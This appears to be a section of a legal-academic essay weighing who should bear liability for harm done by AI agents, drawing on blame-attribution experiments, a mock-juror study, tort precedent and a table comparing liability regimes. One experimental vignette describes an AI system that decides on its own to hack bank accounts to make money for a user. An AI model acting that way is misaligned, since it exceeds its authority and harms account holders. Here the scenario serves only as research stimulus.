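In five experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants also rated each party separately. In the first, 50 people read about an AI system that decided to hack into bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. On average, they gave the system 78 out of 100 for blame and the user 45 (*d* = 0.66). In the second, the user ordered the hacking, and the average ratings were 87 for the user and 47 for the system.

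Blame for the user did fall in some later versions, even though the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. When Carro and Lagnado described the system as a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. Mentioning a developer that had skipped its safety tests also reduced blame for the user, but not for the AI system. These comparisons used people recruited for separate experiments, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. The results suggest that a company could make its customers look less responsible by describing its product as a chain of agents, though the company itself might still be blamed, since participants rated the careless developer harshly.

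Other studies give mixed results:

- Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found that 300 participants held a human reviewer less responsible for a bad legal decision as the AI system did more of the work. The average fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7. But the reviewer also had less authority in those versions, so participants may simply have noticed that she could do less.
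- *The Double Standard of Ownership* reports experiments in which participants never blamed agent-like property more than its owner.
- *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a difference between what people say and what they do. Participants held selfish decision-makers more responsible when the advice they followed came from an AI system and not a human, but did not pay to punish them more.

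Treating AI systems as agents therefore tends to increase the blame they receive, but there is only weak evidence that it protects the companies behind them. Participants in these experiments were never told that an AI system had legal status, so the results are indirect evidence about Teubner's proposal.

### What jurors do with the machine's share

An experiment with mock jurors addresses the legal question more directly. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault for accidents involving AI between the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. About 36% of those who passed a comprehension check gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

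One participant first gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The second time, the same person gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced her compensation by her share of the fault, she would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

How common this is depends on where the AI system's share of the fault should go. Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 cases. In 73% of them, some of its share went to the victim or the user, which is too much if the deployer should receive all of it. If the share should instead be divided among the remaining parties in proportion to their original shares, the victim or the user received too much in only 27%. No comparison group divided the fault twice without hearing about the law, so some participants may just have changed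 their minds.

This is the best experimental evidence for letting courts recognise an agent's wrongdoing. Under a law like Missouri's bill, which says that an AI system cannot be at fault, jurors may assign the victim part of the blame they would have given the machine. Under Beckers and Teubner's rule, jurors could assign 15% of the blame to the agent, and the court could add that to the deployer's share.

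American courts already add an employee's share of fault to the employer's. In *Spencer v Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total took the employer past the 60% threshold at which a defendant can be made to pay everyone's share. A judge could get the same result for an AI agent without giving it legal status, by telling jurors to count its conduct as the deployer's.

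### The answers compared

The table compares the four answers to the supplier case, and an industry fund, on the five functions of accountability. The comparison is for a wholesaler that is solvent and easy to identify. Under attribution to the principal, a business is liable whenever it would have been liable for an employee who did the same thing. The agent with its own assets has limited liability and no compulsory insurance, and the fund works as Beckers and Teubner propose.

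| Answer | Compensating victims | Deterring carelessness | Obliging someone to explain | Placing blame | Preventing a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as a tool | Weak: the supplier must prove carelessness, and everyone was careful | Partial: companies have a reason to take reasonable care, but not to reduce the harm that remains | Partial: the wholesaler must explain its testing and supervision, but may not have to explain the message | Partial: a court can identify a careless company, but there is none in this case | Weak: a wholesaler that wins need not change anything |
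| Attribution to the principal | Strong: the wholesaler pays if a careful clerk would have checked | Strong: the wholesaler bears the loss and controls how it uses the agent | Strong: the wholesaler must defend the message itself | Partial: the wholesaler answers for the message but may not deserve blame | Partial: the wholesaler can restrict the agent, but only the developer can correct the model |
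| Partial legal capacity | Strong: the wholesaler pays for the agent's breach of duty | Strong: the wholesaler bears the same loss, though it may dispute whether its system qualifies | Strong: the court examines the agent's conduct and the wholesaler must account for it | Partial: the court finds a wrong, but the agent cannot deserve blame for it | Partial: the wholesaler can restrict the agent, but cannot correct the model |
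| Legal person with its own assets | Weak: the supplier collects only what the agent has | Weak: the owner can lose only what she put in | Weak: there may be no human officer to question | Weak: the defendant cannot deserve blame, and its owner may avoid scrutiny | Partial: a court can close the entity, but the owner can start another with the same model |
| Industry fund | Partial: it can pay when nobody can trace the harm to one system, but only if the harm was unlawful | Weak: careful and careless companies of the same size pay the same regular fee | Partial: the agency can investigate, but no company has to answer to the victim | Weak: it pays without deciding which company was at fault | Strong: the agency can order companies to change a system or shut it down |
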